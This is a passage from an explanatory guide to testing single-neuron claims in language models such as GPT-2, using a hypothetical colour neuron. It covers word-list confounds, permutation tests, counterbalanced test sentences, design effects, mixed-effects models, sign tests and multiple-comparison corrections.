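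Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research, and five used at least some hand-picked words. Some lists contained words that could themselves produce the association being measured. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which would associate housework with women even if the text did not. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which some texts may mention more often in connection with particular groups.

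Antoniak and Mimno then compared lists meant to represent the same thing. They trained embeddings on two sets of book reviews, one for romance and one for history and biography, and measured how close six lists of words for women came to unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but their results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres and others showed a much larger one, so a scholar's conclusion would depend on the list she chose.

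They also scored how well the two lists in a pair separated, from 0 to 1. A pair with "sister, mother, aunt, grandmother" on one side and "brother, father, uncle, grandfather" on the other scored 0.909. Another pair for the same contrast, with words such as "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" against "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards", scored 0.375. Two lists of surnames that earlier researchers had used to represent Black and white Americans, both of which contained Harris and Robinson, scored 0.050.

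Embeddings of this kind give a word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas a neuron's activation also depends on the preceding words. Antoniak and Mimno expected their results to extend to models that take context into account, but they did not test this. The effect on neurons could be larger or smaller. In either case, their main recommendation applies, which is to compare a word list with other lists for the same concept and check properties such as frequency and part of speech.

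### Shuffled labels

The researcher can check for chance fits with a permutation test, which requires no new sentences. She keeps the ten words and all their activations, but randomly labels five words "colours" and the rest "controls". She then repeats the whole search, records the best selectivity, and does the same for many other random labellings. If the true labels gave a best selectivity of 3.0 and the random ones often reach 3.0 too, chance could easily explain her result.

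Each shuffle has to give a word the same new label for every neuron. This preserves the correlations between neurons and the distributions of their activations, so the test does not assume that neurons are independent or that their activations are normally distributed. The researcher also has to repeat, in each shuffled search, every choice she made in the real one, such as taking the better of two reading positions. A decision to drop "brown" because it looked odd is hard to repeat unless she can turn it into a rule.

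For perfect splits, the average can be calculated without shuffling. Each neuron has one set of five highest words, so exactly one of the 252 labellings makes it look perfect. Averaged over all labellings, the number of perfect neurons is therefore 146, regardless of what the neurons respond to. Shuffling is still useful for finding how much the number varies between labellings. If the true labels produce 400 perfect neurons and hardly any other labelling produces nearly as many, chance alone is a poor explanation for the total, though many of the 400 may still fit by chance.

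A related check tests whether a probing classifier has merely memorised words. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) gave each distinct word a random label and used the same label every time the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Durrani and colleagues subtracted the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task. They call this difference "selectivity", which here describes the probe rather than a neuron's preference for target words.

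Neither check can reveal a confound in the list. If every colour is longer than every control, neurons that respond to word length score highly with the true labels. They usually score much lower with shuffled labels, because shuffling puts long and short words in both groups. The test shows that the true labels match something in the model better than random labels do, but it can't show whether that something is colour or length. Antoniak and Mimno make this point about bias measurement, where permutation tests take no account of words outside the chosen lists. To separate colour from length, the researcher needs short colours such as "red" and "tan" and long controls such as "expensive" and "comfortable".

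## Writing new test sentences with several target words in each

New words in new sentences can show whether a neuron fitted the first ten words by chance, how strong its preference for colours is, and whether some other property explains it. But if the researcher adjusts the new sentences after seeing their activations, she will overfit again. She therefore makes her decisions first and works in this order:

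1. Write down the neuron, the claim, the token at which to read the activation, the measure and the threshold.
2. Write new sentences, or draw them from existing text, without seeing the neuron's activation on any of them.
3. Check that the sentences are natural and use each word in the intended sense.
4. Run the finished set through the model once.
5. Report every sentence and every reading.

### Decisions to make in advance

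The claim must be precise enough that test sentences could show it is false. Huang and colleagues point out that over 30% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean Italian food in general or only the ingredients of pizza. Similarly, "colour-related words" may or may not include "rainbow", "paint" and "dark". If the neuron doesn't activate on "rainbow", the researcher can decide afterwards that "rainbow" doesn't count as colour-related. A better claim would be that the neuron is more active on adjectives that give an object's colour than on other adjectives describing objects.

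The choice of token can change how general a result looks. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probes that read a model's activations at the critical word of a sentence with probes that read them at the end. Both kinds were more accurate on the grammatical phenomenon they were trained on than on others, by an average of 14.0% at the critical word and 6.6% at the end. Single neurons may behave differently from probes, but a researcher who tries both tokens and reports the better result has had two chances to get a good one. The colour researcher decides to read the last token of each colour word.

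She can keep selectivity as the measure and might set the threshold at 1.2, roughly midway between the values for her discovery colours and her discovery controls. She should also write down what result would count against the claim, such as fewer than 80% of the new colour words exceeding the threshold. No rule gives the right percentage, but she has to fix both it and the threshold before she sees the results.

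A researcher who has already seen which words worked in the discovery set may favour similar ones. Experimenters in psychology also tend to have a feel for which words will produce an effect, so hand-picking words can bias a list even before they collect any data. It helps if a colleague who has not seen the readings writes the sentences.

Stowe and Kaan (2006), in a guide to experiments on how people process sentences, recommend writing more sentences than necessary, asking people to rate their plausibility and keeping the best. Dropping a sentence at this stage is harmless because nobody has seen an activation, but any exclusion after the run is suspect. Running the set only once is meant to prevent revisions between runs, since an unchanged second run would give the same readings. A researcher who finds a real mistake, such as a program that read the wrong token, should correct it and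 report both results.

### Old and new words, old and new sentences

A test can change the words, the sentences around them, or both:

| | Old sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Old words** | "She bought a red coat": the discovery set, which tests nothing new | "Behind the shed they found a red bucket": tests the context |
| **New words** | "She bought a purple coat": tests the word list | "Behind the shed they found a purple bucket": tests both |

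Putting the old words in new sentences tests whether the neuron's response depends on the phrase "She bought a". A neuron that fits the five colours only by chance could still pass this test. It might respond to some other property that "red" and "blue" share and "cheap" lacks, and the words would still have that property in the new sentences.

New words in old sentences will expose most neurons of that kind, because "purple" and "pink" are unlikely to share the property too, but a neuron that responds to colours only after "She bought a" would still pass. Only the combination of new words and new sentences tests for both problems. If the neuron fails that test, the other two combinations help to show why. The controls must also be new, because the researcher chose the neuron partly for its low activation on "cheap" and "warm".

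Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, measured how much a classifier's score can depend on whether the test words appeared in its training data. They trained a classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, to judge whether a verb is literal or metaphorical, as in "The committee absorbed the cost". They removed every training example of 30 verbs, then tested the classifier on new sentences containing either these verbs or 30 others that had stayed in the training data. The F1 score was 0.817 on the familiar verbs and 0.672 on the unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give about 0.5. Testing only familiar verbs would have overstated how well the classifier handled new ones, although part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of verbs.

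When Kurtyigit and colleagues hid the verb from a trained classifier, it scored 0.681 on unfamiliar verbs using only the rest of the sentence, about the same as with the verb visible. A neuron could also pass a test with new words in new sentences by responding to the surrounding words. For example, it might respond to any adjective after "They painted the door", not just to colours. To rule this out, the researcher has to put control words in the same places as the colours.

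### A sentence with two colours and two controls

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long dealt with this problem by writing item sets, which are groups of sentences that are the same except for the property under study. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used such sets on language models. Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 sentences from earlier research, 24 for each of three grammatical structures, and changed one word to shift the likely reading. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" leaves only the first reading.

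The colour researcher can put several targets and controls into one sentence, with T for a target and C for a control:

*Behind the shed they found a purple (T) bucket, a broken (C) ladder, a dirty (C) rope and a white (T) chair.*

She then writes three more versions, with the same four adjectives in a different order and the rest of the sentence unchanged:

| Version | Bucket | Ladder | Rope | Chair |
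|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purple (T) | broken (C) | dirty (C) | white (T) |
| 2 | broken (C) | white (T) | purple (T) | dirty (C) |
| 3 | white (T) | dirty (C) | broken (C) | purple (T) |
| 4 | dirty (C) | purple (T) | white (T) | broken (C) |

For each version, she calculates

sentence difference = mean activation on its targets − mean activation on its controls

Suppose the neuron responds slightly to anything about gardens, which adds 0.6 to its activation at every adjective in the sentence. Both means rise by 0.6 and the difference between them stays the same, so the response to gardens isn't counted as a response to colours. Differences in style cancel in the same way. The cancellation is exact only if the topic adds the same amount at every word. GELU makes that unlikely when some activations are close to zero, but the cancellation still removes most of the topic's effect.

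She also tests more words with the same number of sentences. Forty sentences with two colours each give 80 colour readings, although two readings from one sentence provide less evidence than two from separate sentences.

Several targets also help to show what the neuron is responding to. The table gives invented readings for five neurons, in the order in which the adjectives appear:

| What the neuron responds to | Version 1: purple, broken, dirty, white | Version 2: broken, white, purple, dirty |
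|---|---|---|
| Every colour word | 1.8, 0.2, 0.1, 1.7 | 0.2, 1.7, 1.8, 0.1 |
| The sentence as a whole | 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 |
| The first colour word | 1.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Only "purple" | 1.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.8, 0.1 |
| The first adjective | 1.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 |

If the sentence contained only "purple", four of the five neurons would look like colour neurons. The reading at "white" in version 1 shows that three of these do not respond to every colour, but the three give identical readings in version 1 and can be told apart only in version 2. The neuron that responds to the first adjective has a sentence difference of 0.85 in version 1 and −0.85 in version 2, so its apparent preference for colours vanishes when the researcher averages the two. The researcher still needs the individual readings, because the neuron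 that responds only to "purple" keeps a positive average.

### When earlier words affect later ones

The disadvantage of using several targets is that they can affect each other. In GPT-2, the activation at "white" in version 1 depends on everything before it, including "purple". The neuron might respond more weakly or more strongly to a second colour than to the first.

Exact repetition is the best-documented problem. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies "repetition neurons" by comparing each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after a text starts to repeat itself. Such a neuron could look like a colour neuron if the test repeated colours more often than controls. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences that mention their subject twice. Replacing the model's internal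 state with a random one at the second mention had opposite effects at two stages of training, but doing so at the first mention had an effect in the same direction at both stages.

Repetition can also raise or lower a response. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) placed up to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a prompt. Immediately after the copies, the probability that the model would predict the noun again rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When a new clause separated the copies from the prediction, the probability typically rose at first and then fell. In one model, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. The probability fell at least slightly from its peak in all 13 models that Wang tested.

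The researcher can avoid exact repetition by using each colour once per sentence, but a list of different colours may also have an effect. When Wang replaced the copies with words of similar meaning, the four models in that test assigned a combined probability between 10% and 32% to words related to the noun. Wang measured predictions, not neuron activations, but the result suggests that a model may predict a third colour after processing two, and that a neuron that helps to predict colours could become active before the third one appears. The researcher can check this by also measuring the activation at the "a" before each adjective.

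No target word should come first in the text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 2 and several other models mark the first token of a text, and that a few neurons respond to the mark with very large outputs. If GPT-2 has similar neurons, a sentence that begins with "Purple" could give a high reading that has nothing to do with colour. The same neurons also respond to long runs of one repeated token, but they used hundreds of repetitions, so two uses of "purple" in a sentence would probably not have this effect.

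### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means varying the order so that order effects fall equally on targets and controls. The four versions about the shed form a Latin square, in which each adjective appears once in each position. Each adjective also comes directly after each of the other three once. In every version, the two colours have the same average position as the two controls, so a steady rise or fall across the sentence cancels out even within one version.

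This square does not balance the distance between words, since "purple" and "white" are always one or three places apart, never two. *A method for simultaneously counterbalancing condition order and assignment of stimulus materials* (Zeelenberg and Pecher, 2014) describes Latin squares that balance the effects of both immediate neighbours and more distant items, as well as the assignment of materials to conditions.

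The first adjectives are worth analysing separately because no earlier colour can have affected the readings there. All four versions begin with "Behind the shed they found a", so "purple", "broken", "white" and "dirty" follow exactly the same words when they come first. If the neuron responds more strongly to colours than to the other adjectives both in first place and later in the sentence, the researcher can be fairly confident that the list did not create the difference. If it does so only later, the list probably matters.

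She can measure the effect of an earlier colour directly by replacing "purple" in version 1 with another control, such as "wooden". "White" then appears in the same place but without an earlier colour. Comparing only the first and second colours in the original versions would not separate this effect from the effect of position, because the second colour always comes later in the sentence.

People remember sentences, so Stowe and Kaan show each person only one version from each item set. They also add about two unrelated sentences for each experimental one to hide the purpose of the study. GPT-2 retains nothing between separate runs, so a researcher can test it on all four versions without adding unrelated sentences. But if she put all four in one prompt, the model could attend to the earlier versions, which could affect the results for the later ones.

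In a two-way model such as BERT, every word can affect every other. Hanna and Mueller excluded such models because they receive the words on both sides of each token, which makes them unsuitable for studying word-by-word processing. A researcher can still test a neuron in BERT, but the later adjectives can influence even the first. She would need versions with one colour and controls in the other places, and would have to keep everything after the colour the same too.

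### More natural sentences and other senses

A whole set of lists would test only lists, so the researcher also needs sentences of other kinds:

*By evening the sky was pink (T), the air was cool (C), the sand felt damp (C) and the hills looked grey (T).*

She can't just swap "pink" and "cool", because "the air was pink" is odd. She can move whole clauses instead, as in "By evening the air was cool, the sky was pink, the hills looked grey and the sand felt damp". This changes the order but keeps "the sky was" before "pink", and the model may well predict a colour after those words. The sentence is more natural than the one about the shed, but it controls the immediate context less well.

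Her claim concerns adjectives that give an object's colour, so she should also include colour words in other senses, marked S:

*He peeled an orange (S), shook out his torn (C) jacket and opened a black (T) umbrella.*

If the claim is right, the activation should be high at "black" and low at "torn" and "orange". If it is high at "orange" too, the neuron may respond to the word in any sense, or to anything with a typical colour. She would need more sentences to tell which.

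In test sentences for GPT-2, the words that settle a target word's meaning must come before it. "Peeled" comes before "orange", so the activation at "orange" can reflect the fruit meaning. "He told a white lie" is a poorer test because "lie" comes after "white", so the only context that can affect the activation at "white" is "He told a". Both sentences would work in BERT, where "lie" can affect the activation at "white".

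### Matching the control words

Stowe and Kaan distinguish artefacts, which are false effects caused by confounds, from noise. If unfamiliar words appear only in the control sentences, the result may be an artefact. If they appear at random in both groups, they add noise, which can hide a real difference but is less likely to create a false one. Stowe and Kaan therefore match conditions on length, frequency and plausibility, and recommend publishing the averages and standard deviations. They also suggest a statistical test to check that the conditions do not differ, but with only a few words this test can miss large differences, so the averages matter more.

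They recommend measuring word frequency on a logarithmic scale, which reflects ratios rather than differences. In their example collection of 17.9 million words, "basket" occurs 428 times and "beaker" 33 times, while "child" occurs 19,389 times and "woman" 15,241 times. The gap between "child" and "woman" is about ten times as large, but "child" is only about 1.3 times as common as "woman", whereas "basket" is about 13 times as common as "beaker". For GPT-2, the researcher should count frequency in web text if she can, because OpenAI trained the model on web pages. She should also measure word length in both tokens and letters.

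Software can do much of the matching. *LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) presents a program that selects words to a written specification, such as equal length and nearly equal frequency. It can also suggest replacements within a sentence. For "butterfly" in "The man had never seen such an enormous butterfly before", it offers "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery", and the researcher picks the one that makes sense, probably "satellite". Rerunning the same specification with a different random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) produces a new list, which Taylor and colleagues recommend for replications. Generating lists this way also leaves fewer choices to a researcher who hopes for a particular result.

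### Writing by hand, searching a corpus or using a language model

Writing sentences by hand gives the most control. The four versions about the shed, for example, would be hard to find elsewhere. But writing by hand takes time, and one person's sentences tend to resemble each other. If the researcher also wrote the discovery set, both sets may reflect her habits.

A corpus, or collection of existing text, shows how people use the words, including senses the researcher would not have thought of. However, few natural sentences contain two colours and two well-matched controls, and those with several colours are likely to be about a narrow range of things, such as clothes, flags or birds. Kurtyigit and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a corpus of over 17,000 labelled training examples. They wanted 20 training examples for each familiar verb but had to accept ten. Some of the familiar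 verbs in their mainly metaphorical group were metaphorical only 62% of the time, compared with at least 77% for the matching group of unfamiliar verbs.

A language model can write hundreds of sentences in minutes. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to build test sentences, checked them by hand, and found more than 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 does not process words letter by letter. A simple program could catch those mistakes. They also removed sentences in which it was unclear whether a word fitted the description. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they may still produce many sentences with the same rhythm and few situations between them. The researcher should publish her prompt so that others can see what she asked for and generate more sentences in the same way.

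A sensible plan for the colour neuron is to use hand-written item sets for the main comparison and add a random sample of corpus sentences that contain colour words. The item sets can show that colour makes the difference, and the corpus sample can show whether the neuron also responds to colours in ordinary writing. A language model could draft the item sets, as long as someone who has not seen the neuron's activations checks every one.

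## Analysing readings that share a sentence or a word

Suppose the colour researcher's held-out set has 12 sentences, each with four colour words and four controls. She gets 48 readings on colour words, but they give less information than 48 independent observations would. The colour words in a sentence share its topic, its style and many of the words before them, so anything in the sentence that raises the neuron's activation at one will probably raise it at the others too.

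### The design effect

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). It is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from differences between sentences:

ρ = variance between sentences / (variance between sentences + variance within sentences)

If ρ is 0, two readings from one sentence are no more alike than two from different sentences. If ρ is 1, all four colours in a sentence give the same reading, so once one is known the other three add no information.

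For a mean over target words, with m of them in each sentence, the loss of information is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which sharing sentences increases the variance of the mean, compared with the same number of independent readings. The 1 stands for each reading's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ for its correlation with the readings at the other m − 1 targets in its sentence. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 48 readings therefore estimate the mean as precisely as 48 / 2.5, or about 19, independent ones. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the mean is 0.18, but ignoring the shared sentences would give 0.12.

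Adding more colours to the same sentences helps very little. At ρ = 0.5, 12 sentences are equivalent to at most 12 / 0.5 = 24 independent readings, however many colours she uses. Adding 12 more sentences with four colours each would double the effective number of readings from 19 to 38.

Reordered versions of one sentence overlap even more than sentences that share only a frame, because they also contain the same words. A researcher who runs each sentence in several orders to balance out position should average the readings across the orders and count each sentence once.

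### Differences within a sentence

The design effect above applies to the mean over colours alone. Her claim is about the difference between colours and controls, where the overlap can help her because anything that raises the readings for all of a sentence's adjectives equally cancels out.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain this for psychology experiments that test each person under two conditions. Some people score higher than others under both, but this doesn't add to the uncertainty in the difference between the conditions. In the neuron test, the sentence takes the place of the person. If σ² is the variance of individual readings, the variance of the difference between 48 colours and 48 controls is

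- in separate sentences: 2σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / 48
- in the same sentences: 2σ² × (1 − ρ) / 48

With a standard deviation of 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.26 when colours and controls are in separate sentences and 0.12 when they share sentences, which cuts the variance to about a fifth.

This assumes that the gap between colours and controls is equally large in every sentence, apart from chance variation between individual words. But a neuron might respond much more strongly to colours than to controls in sentences about clothes, and only slightly more strongly in sentences about tools. Judd and colleagues give this variation its own term, because it remains in the difference between colours and controls. If the gap varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for shared sentences would rise from 0.12 to 0.18, and she would need more sentences to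 reduce it.

### Clark's argument about words

Readings can share a word as well as a sentence. English has few common colour words, so the researcher will probably use "purple" several times. If the neuron responds to "purple" for a reason unrelated to colour, all the readings on that word will be high.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the resulting error in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example. Two researchers test the same hypothesis with 20 words each and get statistically significant results that contradict each other. Each researcher has treated 20 words as though they were all the words there are. The results may be right for those words, but they don't support a claim about words in general.

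More data can make this worse. In *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, Chang and Lane (2016) cite Clark's point that the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of people in such an experiment grows. Two lists of words nearly always differ slightly by chance, and with enough people any test will detect the difference.

In a neuron study, extra sentences have the same effect as extra people. Suppose a neuron responds no more strongly to colour words than to other words, but its average activation varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 0.5. For any one word, its activation varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.6. A researcher compares ten colour words with ten control words and enters every reading into an ordinary significance test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time. The actual rate is 5% with one sentence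 per word, over a third with ten, and about three quarters with 100. It rises because the test treats every reading as independent, even though 100 sentences per word give 1,000 readings of the same ten colours.

Simulations of psychology experiments gave similar results. In *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) generated data with no real effect. An analysis that allowed for differences between people but ignored differences between words gave false positives 31% of the time with eight people and eight words, and still 24% of the time with 20 people and 40 words. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate.

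Counterbalancing doesn't solve this problem, although Chang and Lane report that researchers often think it does. Moving "purple" through every position in a sentence removes the effect of position, but not the effect of anything peculiar to "purple". Chang and Lane also examined two 2015 issues of a leading journal on memory and language. Of 34 articles whose conclusions were meant to extend to new people and new stimuli, only 12 used a suitable analysis. Brain-imaging research has the same weakness. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, argue that its standard analyses support conclusions only about the exact words or faces in each study.

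### A statistical model with separate terms for words and sentences

Clark's own remedy was an approximate test that combined an analysis by people with an analysis by words. Baayen and colleagues replaced it with a mixed-effects model, which handles both at once, and Judd and colleagues brought the method to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). A mixed-effects model contains fixed effects, which are the quantities the researcher wants to estimate, and random effects, which describe how much a sample of people, words or sentences varies. For the colour neuron, it could be

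activation = b₀ + b₁k + S + Dk + W + e

Here k is +½ for a colour and −½ for a control. The table splits up one invented reading of 1.85, at the word "purple" in the sentence about the shed.

| Term | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | The level midway between the average colour and the average control | 0.90 |
| b₁k | Half the average gap between colours and controls, which is 1.40 | +0.70 |
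| S | The amount by which this sentence raises all its adjectives | +0.30 |
| Dk | Half the amount by which this sentence's gap differs from the average gap, which is −0.20 | −0.10 |
| W | The amount by which "purple" exceeds the average colour in all sentences | +0.20 |
| e | The remainder, which belongs to "purple" in this sentence | −0.15 |

The researcher wants to know b₁, the average gap. S, D and W are the random effects. The software assumes they follow a bell curve around zero and mainly estimates how widely they vary. In a psychology experiment, e would include measurement noise. GPT-2's readings have none, so here e comes from the particular combination of word, sentence and position.

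Bates wrote the software that Baayen and colleagues use, a package for the statistics program R. In its notation the model is

activation ~ kind + (1 + kind | sentence) + (1 | word)

where "kind" is k. The first bracket produces S and D, and the second produces W.

Writing the terms separately also shows what kind of data she should add. With p colours and p controls spread evenly over n sentences, and r readings of each kind, the uncertainty in the gap is approximately

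variance of b₁ = 2 × variance of W / p + variance of D / n + 2 × variance of e / r

S is missing because it cancels within each sentence. Suppose W, D and e have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. With 12 colours and 12 controls in 12 sentences, and 48 readings of each kind, the standard error is 0.26. Doubling the number of sentences reduces it to 0.24, and doubling the number of words instead reduces it to 0.22. With the same 24 words, she can't get it below 0.20 however many sentences she uses. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives a similar formula for the wording of prompts, where more test items can't make up for using a single wording.

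Baayen and colleagues also recommend adding terms for anything that changes during an experiment. Counterbalancing stops order effects from favouring one condition, but leaves them in the data as extra variation. The colour researcher could therefore add a term for an adjective's position in its sentence.

She should choose these terms before she sees the readings, as an example from Baayen and colleagues shows. In the experiment, people had to recognise newly coined words about 40 trials after seeing either the same word or its base word. In the simplest analysis, people were significantly slower after seeing the same word than after seeing the base word. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for response times on the previous trial. When they also allowed for each person's earlier response and the frequency of the base word, and removed outliers, people were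 significantly faster after seeing the same word. Baayen and colleagues have good reasons for preferring the last analysis, but someone without a plan could have stopped at whichever result they liked.

### Are hand-picked words a sample?

The model treats the words as a random sample from a larger population, but the researcher deliberately picked common adjectives that she could match. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), the psychologist Raaijmakers and his colleagues raised this objection to Clark's tests. They added that careful matching and counterbalancing greatly reduce the bias from ignoring words, so a simpler analysis may be enough.

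Baayen and colleagues reply that psychologists don't draw their participants at random either. Most participants come from the local university, yet researchers treat them as a sample because they want to know about language users everywhere. The same applies to words and sentences, since nobody can test all the sentences of a language. Raaijmakers himself later wrote that counterbalancing "does not eliminate the issue of generality" (quoted by Chang and Lane).

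The reply is a good reason to include variation between words in the analysis, but it can't make a hand-picked list representative. If the list contains only common colours, the standard error estimates how much the result would vary with other common colours, and the neuron's response to "taupe" or "vermilion" remains unknown.

The objection is strongest when the population is small. If the claim covers only everyday colour adjectives, the researcher could list perhaps 20 of them and test them all. The choice of colours would then involve no chance, so she could properly treat them as fixed, though her controls and sentences would still be samples.

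### Simpler methods for a small set

Mixed-effects models work poorly on very small datasets. In the simulations with eight people and eight words, the usual significance test for a mixed-effects model gave 8.8% false positives instead of 5%. With 20 people and 40 words, it gave 5.5%. In a worked example with only three people and three words, the software estimated a correlation of exactly −1 between two of the random effects. Baayen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had more terms than the data could support.

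With 12 sentences, the researcher can instead work with the 12 sentence differences (colours minus controls). Suppose she gets these invented values:

1.1, 0.9, 1.4, 0.3, 0.8, −0.2, 1.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.7, −0.1, 1.3

Their mean is 0.75. To see how uncertain it is, she can use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole sentences because drawing individual readings would treat them as independent again. A program draws 12 sentences at random from her 12, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean difference. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the means form an interval, here from about 0.46 to 1.02. With so few sentences, this interval is somewhat too narrow. The standard formula based on the t distribution gives a wider one, from 0.42 to 1.08.

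An even simpler method is to count the sentences in which colours beat controls. In the example, they do so in 10 of 12. If the neuron is indifferent to colour, each sentence is like a coin toss, and 12 tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 66 have exactly ten wins, 12 have eleven and one has twelve:

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

By chance alone, a neuron would therefore get ten or more wins about 2% of the time and nine or more about 7.3% of the time, so ten is the lowest count that meets the usual 5% standard. This method, called the sign test, doesn't assume a bell curve, and one extreme reading can't decide the result. But it doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a neuron that was higher on colours by 0.01 in every sentence would get a perfect score. She should therefore report the mean difference as well.

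Both methods treat sentences as independent, but sentences that share words are not fully independent. If the same four colours appeared in all 12 sentences, a neuron's chance preference for those four could produce 12 wins, and resampling the sentences would not reveal it. The researcher should use as many different words as she can and spread them evenly over the sentences. She can also repeat the sign test by word. If she has matched each of 12 colours with a control word, she averages each word's readings over all its sentences and counts the pairs in which the colour wins.

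Requiring a neuron to pass both the by-sentence and the by-word test is stricter than using either test alone, but it doesn't fully replace the mixed-effects model. When Baayen and colleagues simulated the equivalent rule for people and words, the false-positive rate was 8% in the smaller experiment and 10% in the larger one.

### Testing several candidate neurons

The figure of 0.019 applies to one neuron chosen in advance. Suppose the search on the discovery set left 20 candidates and the researcher tests them all. If colour has no effect on any of them, the expected number that win in ten or more sentences is 20 × 79 / 4,096, or about 0.4. If the neurons are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 32%. Benito-Santos and colleagues make a similar calculation for a design with six tests at the 5% level, where the chance of at least one false positive is more than a quarter.

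The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 candidate neurons, the threshold for each is 0.0025. The probability of 11 or more wins in 12 sentences by chance is 0.0032, which is slightly too high, so a neuron must win in all 12 to pass. With 20 sentences, 17 wins would be enough, because the probability of 17 or more is 0.0013. The correction is also valid for neurons that rise and fall together.

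She divides by 20, rather than by the 36,864 neurons in the original search, because she is testing only 20 neurons on the held-out sentences. If she looks at the held-out readings of 500 neurons and reports the best 20, she has to divide by 500.

Other corrections are less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest probability with 0.05 / 20, the next smallest with 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first probability above its threshold. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass, which suits a researcher who will test those neurons again. Benito-Santos and colleagues warn against applying any correction mechanically, since a stricter threshold also misses more real effects. It is often best to pick one neuron from the discovery set and test only that one.

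### Averages that hide a few words

A neuron can pass these sentence-level tests and still respond to very few colours. The table gives invented mean activations for two neurons on eight new colours. Both average 0.4 on the controls.

| Colour | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| pink | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| purple | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| grey | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| orange | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| white | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| black | 1.9 | 0.3 |
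| gold | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| silver | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| **Mean** | **1.8** | **1.8** |

The means are identical, but neuron B responds only to "pink" and "purple". If every sentence contains one of those two words, neuron B will probably win in all 12 sentences. The researcher's earlier rule requires at least 80% of the new colours to exceed a threshold of 1.2. Neuron A passes with all eight colours, and neuron B fails with only two. The variation between words also distinguishes the neurons, since the standard error of the mean across the eight colours is 0.05 for neuron A and 0.98 for neuron B.

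Chang and Lane construct a similar case, in which people rate three flavours of ice cream and three flavours of cake. The cakes average 4.00, 4.00 and 4.33 in one version of the data, and 2.00, 2.33 and 8.00 in the other. Each person's average is the same in both versions, so a test on those averages gives the same significant preference for ice cream (p = 0.024). A mixed-effects model that includes the flavours gives p = 0.024 for the first version and p = 0.384 for the second, where one popular cake could have changed the result.

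The most useful plot has one row per word and one dot per reading, with the rows sorted by mean and the controls on the same scale. The colours would form a band above the controls for neuron A, but for neuron B two rows would be far to the right and the other six would be among the controls. A grid with a row per word, a column per sentence and darker shading for higher activations would also show if a neuron responds to colours in only a few sentences.

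A per-word table should give each word's number of readings, mean, lowest and highest readings, length in tokens, and frequency. Readers can then check whether the words with high readings have something other than colour in common. The researcher can also recalculate the gap with each word left out in turn. Leaving out "pink" lowers neuron B's mean on colour words from 1.8 to 1.1 but hardly changes neuron A's.

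If she finds a neuron like B, she may decide that it really responds to pinkish colours. This could be true, but she formed the claim from these readings, so she needs new sentences to test it.

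## What happened when neuron findings were tested on new sentences

A researcher can check a neuron finding on new sentences in two ways, and the results can differ. She can re-test the same neuron to see whether it still responds more strongly to colour words than to controls, or she can repeat the whole search on the new sentences and see whether she finds the same neuron.

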